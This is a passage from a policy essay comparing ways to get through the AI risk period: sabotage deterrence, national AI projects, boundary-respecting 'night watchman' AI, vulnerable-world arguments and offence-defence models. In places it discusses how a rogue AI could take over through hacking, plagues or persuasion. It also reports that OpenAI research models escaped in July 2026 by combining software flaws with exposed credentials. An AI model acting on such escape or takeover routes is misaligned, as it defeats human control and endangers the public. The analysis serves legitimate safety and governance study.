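The largest projects are fairly easy to find at present, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips. Judging whether a project is dangerous is harder, because the same chips can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions, and an outsider may not know which they are doing. Suppose, for illustration, that the world has 10,000 large data centres and that five of them are training something dangerous. A monitoring system that detects all five but also flags 1 per cent of the others would raise about 100 false alarms, so about 95 per cent of its alarms would be wrong.

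Interrupting a project could mean anything from a court order to a military strike. Keeping it stopped would take indefinite effort, because the people who ran it would still know how to do it and would need less hardware as methods improved. If the number of chips needed for a given model halved every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years, and searching for large data centres would no longer find it.

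The most detailed published strategies for stopping others leave these tasks to governments, which would use their spies, hackers and armed forces. None of these strategies depends on verified AI.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A state might stop a rival's AI project just by threatening to wreck it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

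Hendrycks and colleagues consider a state that sees a rival racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all kinds of thinking. The rival could lose control of its AI and endanger the state's survival, or keep control and have the state at its mercy. So the state will try to disable the project before it succeeds, and a rival that expects this has little reason to begin. They think the great powers are already in this position, and that it needs no treaty.

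They doubt that anybody could protect such a project. Putting a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still sabotage it. For terrorists and small hostile states, which may not respond to threats, they propose denying access to advanced chips instead. Governments would license sales and track where the chips go, and a chip that crossed a forbidden border would disable itself.

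The threat of sabotage has to be very credible to work. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100, having its project wrecked at −20, and leaving things as they are at 0. It will hold back only if it thinks sabotage is more than 83 per cent likely to succeed. Suppose it also suspects that a rival is racing in secret, so that holding back is worth −50. Racing is then better even if sabotage is certain to succeed, because −20 is better than −50. With these figures, the threat restrains a government only if it also trusts its own ability to find and stop the other side.

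In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's technical governance team argues that the standoff is stable only while states can see and sabotage one another's projects. The team thinks both conditions probably hold now, while training needs so many chips, but may not last. Each project's security would also have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing its AI but weak enough to let a rival government in.

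Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so it need not rely on spying. They also suggest AI inspectors that would examine a project's code on site and report only whether it was building a destabilising model. Verification could prove that the inspectors' software releases only that one-word answer. The proof would not ensure that the operator let the inspectors see everything, including any second data centre.

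Escalation is the more serious worry. The MIRI team rates the risk of war as high under this strategy. Nuclear deterrence threatens a response to an attack that everyone can see, whereas this kind of deterrence threatens to attack first, based on an intelligence estimate. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state might think it could keep such an attack limited by using hackers or conventional weapons, which makes an attack more likely. The victim may not see the attack as limited.

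Hendrycks and colleagues want the powers to spell out in advance the steps from spying to open conflict, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a general war. They also want data centres far from cities, which would save lives in a missile strike. The agreed steps are less reassuring, because a government whose systems are failing would still have to guess how far the attacker means to go.

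Critics also ask how the standoff ends. Hendrycks and colleagues write that it is "not meant to persist for decades". They expect states that want the benefits of better AI to open their projects to checks, because that would make sabotage less likely. The MIRI team hopes for a similar transition to an agreement, but lists how to achieve it as an open research question. Until then, each side has to keep its own data centres open to attack while new methods make it easier to run projects in secret.

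### A national project

A government could instead try to win the race to advanced AI and then stop everyone else. In the MIRI team's version, the US National Project, the United States races to build advanced AI and then takes control of AI development worldwide. The team bases this on scenarios by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Among published strategies, it comes closest to a pivotal act, carried out by a state instead of a lab.

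The team lists seven difficulties. The project has to stay ahead of other countries, avoid war with them, keep advanced AI away from terrorists and get past any limits in hardware or software. It also has to keep control of what it builds, turn its lead into a decisive advantage and avoid an authoritarian seizure of power at home. If it had an independent 90 per cent chance of overcoming each difficulty, it would have a 48 per cent chance of overcoming all seven. The chances are not really independent, since a large lead would make several of the difficulties easier. The team rates the risk of misuse by terrorists as low, but the risks of war, loss of control and permanently bad government as high.

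Katzke and Futerman argue against the plan from its supporters' own assumptions. Supporters of racing assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. But then China and Russia would also know it, so they would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack it before it finished. The United States could avoid this risk only if its rivals did not understand what was happening, if it kept the project secret, or if its rivals expected to win the race. The first contradicts the assumption that states are well informed, and secrecy is probably impossible for something so large. If rivals reasonably expect to win, the United States might lose.

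They add that advocates have given Beijing and Moscow good reason to worry. In a 2024 essay, Amodei proposed that democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union fell. Hendrycks and colleagues also reject a national project. They imagine a compound in the American desert, visible to satellites, where many of the best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals.

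Supporters reply that the race is inevitable, and that hoping for cooperation lets an authoritarian state win. This argument is strong if the other side is already racing but much weaker if it would race only because of the American project, and nobody outside the governments concerned can be sure which is true.

Verified AI would help most in preventing loss of control. But a rival would fear a superintelligence controlled by its enemy as much as an uncontrolled one, so a convincing proof that the system obeys its owners would not remove the rival's motive for attacking first. The proof might strengthen that motive, since the rival could no longer hope that the project would fail by itself.

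### What the proof would cover

If a state had a verified system that could interrupt training in a foreign data centre, a proof could show that the system acts only on a given list of machines, which would limit its side effects, and that it stops after thirty days. Kolly and Segerie list other limits in Dalrymple's original plan. A system might work only in one part of its environment or at one level of detail, and several separate policies might have to agree before it acted, much as aircraft use triplicate computers. For the people affected, an interruption that ends in a month and leaves everyone else's files alone is far better than a missile strike.

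However, the limits are guaranteed only if the world model is accurate, and this one would describe someone else's equipment. The owner of a power station can open the firewall box and check that it matches the model. An attacker has to rely on spies, whom the target has good reason to mislead. If the attacker doesn't know that a hospital rents some of the listed machines, the attack could make patients' records unreachable even though the proof is valid.

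The certificate might reasonably reassure the attacker's own ministers, but it would do little to reassure the target, which bears the risk. To check it, the target would need the specification and a full description of the system, which would also show the target how to evade the system. Even then, the target could not tell whether the system inside its network was the one described.

Consent is one of three important matters the proof would not cover. A specification could require the target's signed permission before the system acts, and a gatekeeper could check the signature, but a state that has the target's permission no longer needs to coerce the target.

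The proof also would not show whether the specification is just. The checker confirms that the system meets its specification, whoever wrote it. A government that wanted to ruin a commercial competitor could define "dangerous project" broadly enough to include that competitor, and the certificate would still be valid.

The third is the rival's response, which a world model captures worst. If the proof has to cover a set of possible behaviours, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for people, the set for a nuclear-armed government has to include nuclear retaliation. Suppose the specification allows at most a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, and analysts put the chance of nuclear retaliation between one in 1,000 and one in 20. The proof must hold for one in 20, so it fails, and the gatekeeper blocks the operation. If the model left out retaliation, the proof could succeed, but only by assuming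 that the danger does not exist.

Better data won't settle the figure soon. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did, so nobody can know how China or the Soviet Union would have responded. The governments being modelled also hide their plans, and may change them once they learn what the model predicts. Kolly and Segerie acknowledge that using a set of models does not help with possibilities nobody has thought of.

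Someone who favours prevention can correctly object that doing nothing would also fail a specification that covers the state of the whole world, if the rival's AI has, say, a one in ten chance of killing everyone. But then neither course has a proof, and people have to choose by estimating the odds, as they would without verified AI.

### Whether a peaceful laboratory counts as an attack

Dalrymple hoped that his ban on crossing boundaries would avoid some of these judgements. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* reproduces Critch's definition of a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions of physical or abstract space. His examples include a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, the firewall around a computer network and a national border.

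The mathematical version uses a Markov blanket, a set of variables *B* that separates an inside *I* from an outside *O*. Once the state of *B* is known, the inside and the outside carry no further information about each other:

P(*I*, *O* | *B*) = P(*I* | *B*) × P(*O* | *B*)

For a firewall, *B* is the traffic that passes through it. If an intruder tampers with the machines inside by some other route, the equation no longer holds, and a system could in principle detect the violation without information about human values.

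Shutting down from abroad a laboratory that trains AI peacefully means crossing at least one of its firewall, its fence and a national border, so the ban rules out the shutdown, however dangerous the laboratory's work may be.

Dalrymple also proposed a more active role in August 2022, in messages collected in *boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality*. He described a "night watchman", a single dominant AI that would guarantee its citizens basic security and do nothing else. Everyone could then have their own AI, because the night watchman would keep them from going to war. He warned that a single failure of its robustness could lose everything. The philosopher Robert Nozick had popularised the "night-watchman state", a government that does little more than protect people from violence and theft.

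The night watchman AI would have a goal instead of a prohibition. It tries to raise the lowest score among citizens. A citizen scores 0 if nobody violates their boundaries and they have enough basic natural resources, and less than 0 otherwise. Suppose being killed scores −100, having one's laboratory closed by force scores −2, and a laboratory has a probability *p* of building an AI that kills everyone. If the night watchman leaves the laboratory alone, everyone's expected score is −100*p*. If it closes the laboratory, the lowest score is the owner's −2. So it closes the laboratory when *p* is above 2 per cent.

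The laboratory thus counts as a violation if the estimate of *p* used is high enough. The night watchman would close every frontier laboratory if it used Yudkowsky's estimate and none if it used a confident optimist's. The rule also has odd effects because only the lowest score counts. Closing a thousand laboratories is no worse than closing one, and putting a single neighbour at a 3 per cent risk of death is as bad as putting everybody at that risk.

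In February 2023 Dalrymple wrote that a night watchman able to "credibly threaten force" was necessary if powerful AIs with alien minds might arise, but that perhaps it should only defend boundaries, including those of aggressors. This limit works for an invasion, since a defender can stop tanks at the border without entering the other country. It works less well for AI development, because training a model crosses nobody's boundary, and once the model escapes it may be too late to stop it.

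Dalrymple's formal definition also lacked an account of consent. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a dialogue from February 2024, he gives the example of a surgeon who cuts into a patient to remove a tumour. Without a "boundary protocol" for giving permission, an overzealous protector would stop the operation. He said he did not yet see how to work out the mathematics of these protocols. Without them, a system would also be unable to distinguish an inspector invited by a laboratory from an intruder.

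He agreed in the same dialogue that nations and institutions might have boundaries too. A commenter replied that some boundaries, such as property and sovereignty, depend on local law and custom, and that designers could adopt the legal ones. That would work inside one country, but when one country's law permits a training run and another's forbids it, the designers have to choose between them.

Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024) describes a 2024 workshop on the mathematics of boundaries where conversations were "fraught and halting" because participants thought in different mathematical frameworks and had to translate what the others said. Its author instead wanted the workshop to discuss what "boundary" and "boundary violation" mean.

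It also seems right to cross some boundaries, and a commenter on the compilation gave the example of killing Hitler in 1940. The compiler wondered whether the theory should therefore minimise the total number of violations, but disliked how close this came to utilitarianism, which judges acts by their overall consequences. A system that minimised total violations could justify closing almost any laboratory if it forecast that the laboratory might do something bad enough.

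### Who would decide

Neyman (2025), in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, addresses the question more directly. He arrived at the night-watchman idea independently of Dalrymple, and he assumes that developers have learned to make superintelligent AI trustworthy. His night watchman would monitor the world closely enough to prevent invasions and large-scale bioterrorism. It would either stop training runs that might produce a comparable AI or audit the results. It would also improve itself so that other people could safely build more capable systems over time.

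For disputes about what its rules mean, he suggests a court-like body, or instructing the system to predict what a certain panel of people would agree on. Another of his options is a fair bargain among the world powers, weighted by how much power each has. He wants the major powers to accept the rules before anyone builds the system, and to verify that it follows them. He thinks a compromise is within reach but might need an exception letting China invade Taiwan. Under that exception, Taiwan would lose protection because a stronger party insisted, even though its boundary is as clear as any laboratory's.

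A commenter doubted that impartial judgement would be easy to obtain even from a perfectly trustworthy AI, noting that impartial people have always been available and powerful states have rarely deferred to them. Neyman relies on the major powers' consent, which answers much of the objection that one actor decides for everyone. But smaller countries and private laboratories would still live under rules they had not accepted.

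### How much time it would buy

Stopping other projects is meant to give careful people time to solve the remaining problems. *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, a post by Cederborg, argues that time pressure might then come from within the group in charge.

Cederborg imagines a project that improves human intelligence over several generations. Its members build a limited AI that copies their minds into software and removes every outside threat, so they seem to have unlimited time. Then the newest and cleverest generation notices that the latest improvement has changed its values. The others could discover this at any moment and take away its vote. That generation's only chance to influence the future is to persuade everyone to launch a final, all-powerful AI now, before anybody has properly checked what that AI should aim for.

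The scenario is elaborate, and Cederborg offers it only as one example of a general problem. A simpler version needs no unusual technology. Suppose the public controls the limited AI and a referendum can launch the final one with a two-thirds majority. If one faction has 70 per cent support and loses a percentage point each year, it can win for only a little over three years. It may gamble on a flawed plan rather than wait and let people with other values decide.

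A gatekeeper could reduce this pressure by enforcing a proved delay, with no launch for twenty years whatever the vote. But the factions will fight over any power to change the delay, and without that power the group cannot correct a mistake in it. A proved time limit on the prevention itself reassures people who fear permanent control, but it also gives every rival a date by which to be ready to start again.

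## Is defence enough if others keep building dangerous AI?

If defences could withstand whatever anyone else built, nobody would need to spy on foreign laboratories or shut them down. Almost everyone in the debate agrees that better defences help, but they disagree about whether defences will keep helping as dangerous AI becomes cheaper and more people get hold of it.

### Counting attempts

A simple model makes the disagreement easier to follow. Its figures are illustrative. Suppose that people using AI, or AI systems acting on their own, make *a* attempts a year to cause a catastrophe, and that each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *s*. When *s* is small, the chance that every attempt in *T* years fails is very nearly

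exp(−*a* · *s* · *T*)

If there are ten attempts a year to cause a catastrophe, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of avoiding one for ten years is about 37 per cent. If better defences cut each attempt's chance of success to 0.1 per cent, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe rises to about 90 per cent.

Hardening lowers *s*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and prevention lowers *a*, the number of attempts a year. Only their product matters, so reducing the attempts from ten a year to one would also raise the chance that none succeeds to 90 per cent. With these figures, hardening achieves as much as prevention without interfering with other people's property.

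The outlook is worse if attempts multiply. If there are ten in the first year and the number doubles every year, there will be 10,230 over ten years. Even with *s* at 0.1 per cent, the chance that they all fail is then about one in 28,000. If *s* also halves every year, the danger stays the same each year and the chance that they all fail returns to 90 per cent. Whether defence is enough therefore depends on whether *s* can fall as fast as *a* rises.

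### The black ball

Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gave the best-known reason to think that *s* may stay high whatever defenders do. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. One day somebody may draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

His main example is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. He imagines that anyone could make one from a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. If governments banned nuclear physics, scientists elsewhere would rediscover the method. Governments could also confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide theirs. Before long, fanatics, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would be destroying cities.

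Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which is roughly the present one, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing even the worst crimes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

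Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction and that no threat could deter them. In a world of eight billion people, that is more than 8,000. If the police caught 99.9 per cent of them in time, eight would still succeed. Civilisation could survive the loss of eight cities, but probably not eight releases of a pathogen that could kill billions.

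He estimates that halving the number of such people would reduce the risk by only 5 to 10 per cent. Nobody knows how destructive the technology would be, so the number of attackers needed to ruin civilisation could be one, or thousands. Halving helps only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one. If the uncertainty covers a range from 1 to 100,000, spread evenly over the five powers of ten, the chance of that is log₁₀ 2 ÷ 5, or about 6 per cent. Hardening that halves *s* also halves the number of successful attacks, so it would reduce the risk by a similarly small amount.

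He thinks a general ability to cope with black balls would require worldwide surveillance in real time. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, software that interprets the recordings, and officers who step in when something looks suspicious. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and deliberately says almost nothing about the system's drawbacks, which he considers well known. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* complains that critics often misread him, and says he calls mass surveillance necessary only if one malicious use of some biological technology could kill billions.

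Bostrom also accepts that a vulnerability can end. Easy nukes would stop being a danger once people could affordably keep the explosions from doing unacceptable damage. His argument therefore counts against hardening only where no affordable defence exists, but a single technology of that kind would be enough to make hardening inadequate.

### Weaknesses that defences share

The survival model assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, and security engineers often make a similar assumption about layers of defence. Suppose an attacker has to get through three layers, each of which stops 90 per cent of attempts. If the layers fail independently, *s* is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that 1 per cent of attempts exploit something that all three layers share, such as an administrator's password. Then *s* rises to about 1.1 per cent, almost all of it from the shared weakness,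 and with ten attempts a year the chance of surviving ten years falls from 90 per cent to 33 per cent.

Attackers look for such weaknesses, and they can use a proof to rule out the parts it covers. A sensible attacker facing the verified firewall would steal the key or get in through an engineer's laptop. If proofs stopped 35 per cent of catastrophic attacks, in line with ARIA's estimate for the cost of ordinary ones, *s* would fall from 1 per cent to 0.65. The chance of surviving ten years would then be 52 per cent instead of 37, and lower if attackers who had lost their usual route found another.

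Verified components can also spread a weakness. If a thousand utilities install the same firewall, they all rely on the same world model, and an attacker who discovers that the model omits power cuts can exploit the omission at every utility. A thousand different firewalls would probably contain more flaws in total, but they would not all fail at once. The designers of the shared firewall can fix every copy with one correction, though, if they learn of the flaw before an attacker does.

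The best remedy depends partly on whether defences share weaknesses. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that no attack can get through the world's defences, and a 10 per cent chance that they contain a common flaw that lets each attempt succeed with probability 10 per cent. The average *s* is 1 per cent, as in the first example, but the chance of surviving ten years is 90 per cent, because survival depends almost entirely on whether the flaw exists. Halving the number of attempts from 100 to 50 makes almost no difference, since if the flaw exists, at least one of the 50 would almost certainly succeed. Looking for the flaw and repairing it could remove nearly all the danger.

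Until recently, attacks shared weaknesses too. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) point out that worms and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) follow the same script on every machine, so a single patch can stop every copy. Defenders lose this advantage against AI agents that adapt at each step.

### Speeding up the defences

Bostrom recommends trying to develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, turned a similar idea into a political programme he calls d/acc (decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration). In *d/acc* (2025), he proposes speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, provided they don't give more power to central authorities.

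He argues that the two aims support each other. Where attack is easy, people either live with a constant risk of catastrophe or someone takes charge as their protector and never gives up power. He distrusts central control because central authorities are often a source of danger themselves, and he mentions the possibility that research funded by major governments started the Covid-19 pandemic.

Buterin lists three ways an AI might take over the world: hacking computers, releasing a plague, and persuading people to trust it or distrust one another. Formal verification would help mainly against hacking. Against a plague, he relies on clean air, early detection and vaccines that laboratories everywhere can make. Against persuasion, he suggests tools such as Community Notes, the crowd-written corrections on the social network X, and prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

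He illustrates the idea with a pandemic in 2042. Pocket testers detect the new virus in the air, and buildings already filter most of it out. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. That is enough to push the number of people each patient infects below one, and the outbreak dies out in two months. In this story, the defence works without anyone having to make the other 40 per cent comply.

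The objection to his programme that he found most compelling came from AI safety researchers. They argued that half a century would be enough to build all these defences, but that AI as capable as people might be three years away and superintelligence three years after that. He accepted that on such a schedule the world might also have to slow down dangerous work, and offered two ways to do it.

One is legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe. This would give hospitals, laboratories and data centres a strong financial reason to harden their systems, which would lower *s* without anyone having to find the attackers. The other is a "soft pause", which works much like Tegmark and Omohundro's tokens. Industrial AI hardware would need three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties.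 Withholding the signatures could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. The signatures would authorise all devices or none, so no government could exempt its own army. He worries about this because he thinks military projects are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

He calls both measures temporary stopgaps. He estimates that in about five years a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today. So even a leading advocate of defence would add some restraint if time were short, and would expect the restraint to stop working after a few years.

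Some scholars of international relations doubt that a technology is defensive by nature. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance (pt. 1)* argues that a technology's effect depends mostly on how rivals respond to one another, so peace comes more from statecraft than from invention. It still describes some defensive acceleration as very promising, especially in biotechnology. The argument about rivals' responses is a reason to treat *s* as changing when attackers adapt, and to be wary of estimates made before they have had time to do so.

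Others take comfort from history, since death rates in war show no clear long-run trend even though weapons have changed enormously. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that deaths in conflict don't measure the offence-defence balance, because they also depend on how often people choose to fight. A weapon that made attack very easy might cause few deaths for decades because everyone was afraid to use it, and then cause a great many.

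### Why more spending can help attackers first and defenders later

Better AI tools for finding software flaws help both attackers and defenders. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked which side gains when both increase their efforts.

Suppose a system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, both at random, and the defender fixes whatever it finds. Each flaw the attacker finds has a chance of (*N* − *D*)/*N* of having escaped the defender. On average, the attacker is left with

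*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

flaws that only it knows about, which security researchers call zero-days. With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days left to the attacker, on average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first the two sides search different places, and the attacker profits from whatever the defender has missed. Later the defender has searched nearly everywhere, so the attacker has little left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of an invasion, where an attacker breaks through the thinly held parts of a front until the defender has enough troops to hold all of it. They compare this to building a border wall. A wall along the whole border is far more than twice as good as a wall along half of it, because attackers can go round the shorter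 one. France's Maginot Line failed in 1940 because it did not extend along the Belgian border.

The result depends on the number of flaws being finite and on defenders finding them faster than programmers add new ones. Defenders do better the more the two sides tend to find the same flaws. If both used the same AI model, for example, defenders would probably already have fixed whatever the attackers found. Finding a flaw helps defenders only if the owners of the affected machines install the fix.

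The pattern is also not universal. They doubt that it applies to missile defence, although it may apply to defence against drone swarms. It seems a poor fit for biology. A program has a fixed number of flaws to find, but an attacker can keep designing new pathogens, and a defender can't examine them all in advance.

Verified software fits very well. Proving that a program has no memory errors rules out every flaw of that kind at once, so the defender goes straight to the bottom row of the table and skips the dangerous middle. If programmers also prove new code before releasing it, such flaws do not return. A valid proof also holds however intelligent the attacker is, as long as the attack stays within the world model. Few other defences have this property, and it is the best reason to think that verified AI could make defence last.

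### Copying the rogue's strategy

Paul Christiano's case for defence rests on what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption. Suppose people with aligned AI control 99 per cent of the world's computers, land and money, and a rogue AI controls 1 per cent. If the rogue AI finds a good way to grow, such as building factories or designing better chips, the aligned AIs can do the same with 99 times as much to invest. The rogue AI should therefore still control only about 1 per cent of resources in the future, even if nobody stops it from being built.

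The argument requires the aligned AIs to be about as capable as the rogue and free to act as quickly, because a small handicap compounds. Suppose the rogue starts with 1 per cent of all resources and doubles them every year, while the defenders' AIs, slowed by safety checks, grow theirs by only half. The rogue then catches up in about 16 years. If AI sped up the economy so much that this growth happened every month instead, it would catch up in about 16 months. Proof is a way to make the defenders' AIs trustworthy, but a gatekeeper that required it would slow them down, while the rogue would need no proof.

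Some strategies also work for only one side. A rogue AI could start a pandemic or ruin the harvest, and people would gain nothing by copying it, since machines don't get sick or eat. The defenders have to be able to block such an attack, which is again a question about *s*. People who accept the argument reply that an economy with 99 per cent of the resources could block it with physical barriers, sterilisation and detectors everywhere, and could find every software flaw that a much poorer attacker might find.

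That reply is convincing for a rich and united civilisation that had aligned AI well before the rogue appeared. But the 99 per cent in the example belongs to thousands of companies and nearly 200 governments, which would have to agree to spend it on defence. And if the rogue comes first, or trusted AIs turn out to share its aims, the defenders may have no trustworthy AI capable enough to copy what it does.

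### Cyberattack in 2026

AI can now carry out some cyberattacks almost unaided. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, AI systems in 2023 could barely complete the apprentice-level tasks set by the UK AI Security Institute. The best models now complete nearly all of them and up to 73 per cent of the tasks that used to require about ten years' experience. In April 2026 the institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could each complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion. The networks were small and weakly defended, so this doesn't show that the models could break into a well-protected bank. Developers have released stronger models since.

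Criminals and spies have started to use these abilities. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, probably backed by the Chinese state, that was using Claude to attack about thirty organisations. AI agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. In the fastest 25 per cent of intrusions in 2025, attackers stole data four times as quickly as a year earlier, leaving human defenders less time to notice.

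Defenders are finding far more flaws too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that new models abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. In 2025, the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program used by huge numbers of devices, were flooded with AI reports of bugs that didn't exist. They now receive more reports of genuine vulnerabilities than they did before AI.

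Those increases don't show which side is winning, because both sides find more flaws in every row of the table above, including the rows where the attacker's advantage is growing. If the number of new finds began to fall while the tools kept improving, that would be a good sign that defenders were running out of flaws to find.

In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) reviewed how attackers and defenders were using AI. They judged that AI would probably favour attackers in the short term, and that defenders could gain the advantage later if they coordinated. This conclusion matches the pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe derived from theory. At the time, most AI-driven attacks on software were still laboratory demonstrations, but criminals were already using AI on a large scale to deceive people, which no proof about software would have prevented.

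How long the dangerous stage lasts depends partly on how quickly the ability to attack spreads. The developer of a closed model can refuse harmful requests and watch for misuse. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, remove the safeguards and run it unobserved. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability measured. If that is right, by April 2027 at the latest anyone with enough hardware will be able to do what the best closed models could do in April 2026.

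The lag gives defenders a head start, and a large part of the industry has asked everyone to use it. In OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the signatories warned of a "limited window" in which to strengthen defences. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), they published the call on 27 August 2026 and said organisations had only months to prepare. They want companies to treat defence as an emergency, governments to pay for it where hospitals and water utilities can't, and AI developers to give defenders access to their models.

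OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* puts the number of signatories at 156 and describes how a company might do this in six weeks. AI agents would search its code for flaws, test whether each one is real, find out who is responsible for it, write a patch and check the repaired system. The payments company Ramp fixed about 100 problems in six days this way. That is impressive but hard to interpret without knowing how many problems remained, and AI-written patches often fix only part of a flaw.

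OpenAI and many of the other signatories sell the tools they recommend. But Casper and Mindermann, whose report drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also concluded that efforts to prevent harm were not enough. They made society's resilience a separate research priority this year because incidents are increasing.

Software companies can make good use of a window of 3 to 12 months because they can update their products overnight. Infrastructure takes much longer to update, and utilities may need decades to replace old controllers. For equipment that owners can't patch, the signatories recommend other protective measures, such as restricting what can reach it. A verified firewall is a strong form of that restriction.

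The escape of OpenAI's research models in July 2026 showed why patches and proofs are not enough. The models broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by combining software vulnerabilities with exposed credentials. A proof could have ruled out some of the vulnerabilities, but even verified software would have accepted a valid password from an intruder.

So far, AI seems to help defenders who control their own code and can install a fix within days, and to help attackers against everyone else. Many of the organisations society depends on most, including hospitals and water companies, do not meet those conditions.

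### When hardening ends the danger

The acute risk period can end while people can still build dangerous AI, if something reliably stops that AI from causing an irreversible catastrophe. In the survival model, the danger in a given year is *a* × *s*. If it stays at 1 per cent, the world has a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten years but only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, and a catastrophe comes eventually. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the danger in all future years adds up to 2 per cent, which leaves a 98 per cent chance that the catastrophe never happens. Defences therefore have to improve faster than attempts multiply to end the period.

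A single round of hardening only delays the danger. If attempts double every year, cutting *s* to a tenth of its value postpones a given level of danger by log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 years, and cutting it to a hundredth postpones it by about 6.6 years. Attempts can't double forever, because computers and people are limited, but they could double for long enough to use up those gains.

Hardening could end the period if four conditions held together.

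1. For every route to an irreversible catastrophe, there is a defence that eventually becomes cheaper than the attack. Bostrom's black balls are the cases where none exists.
2. Owners install these defences wherever one success could bring down everything else, including in places that can't afford them.
3. People who want the defences to hold keep most of the world's resources, and have AI about as capable as any rogue's and trustworthy enough to use.
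4. Defenders find shared weaknesses and gaps in their world models, and repair them, before an attacker can do irreversible damage.

Software comes closest to meeting the first condition, because proofs can remove whole classes of flaw for good. The obstacles are mostly old equipment, lack of money and human error, which determined governments could reduce over a decade or so, if they have that long. Biology doesn't meet the condition yet, since someone could release a new pathogen before anybody had a vaccine, and few buildings have air clean enough to stop it spreading. Persuasion is further from meeting it, because nobody knows how to specify formally what it would mean for a population to be safe from manipulation. Hardening with the defences available in 2026 would therefore delay the danger from other developers' AI but not remove it.

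The time gained by hardening defences is valuable if people use it to lower the danger permanently, for example through better vaccines and air filters, alignment research or an agreement. Hardening can also limit the remaining danger to a few governments and companies, if it defeats every attacker except those with the largest data centres and the best engineers. Other governments can find these actors' data centres by satellite and know whom to contact.

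## Can hardening threaten rivals or turn into prevention?

Governments that harden their own systems will still watch their rivals, and hardening could lead to the conflicts its supporters hope to avoid. It may make rivals feel less safe, or a defender may gradually extend it until it becomes coercive prevention.

### The security dilemma

Many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours. But Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and that navy could also raid coasts and cut off colonies. Germany knew that its overseas trade would be at Britain's mercy in any quarrel, whatever Britain intended.

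Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends mostly on whether attack or defence is easier and whether an observer can tell a defender's equipment from an attacker's. A fort can't invade anyone, so a neighbour has little reason to fear it. These two conditions give four cases, and the table adds examples from AI and biology.

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **The equipment looks alike** | "Doubly dangerous": AI finds flaws faster than owners can patch them | A milder dilemma: the same AI, once owners patch within days |
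| **The equipment looks different** | No dilemma, but aggression still pays: clean air and masks against a cheap new pathogen | "Doubly stable": proved software that everyone has installed |

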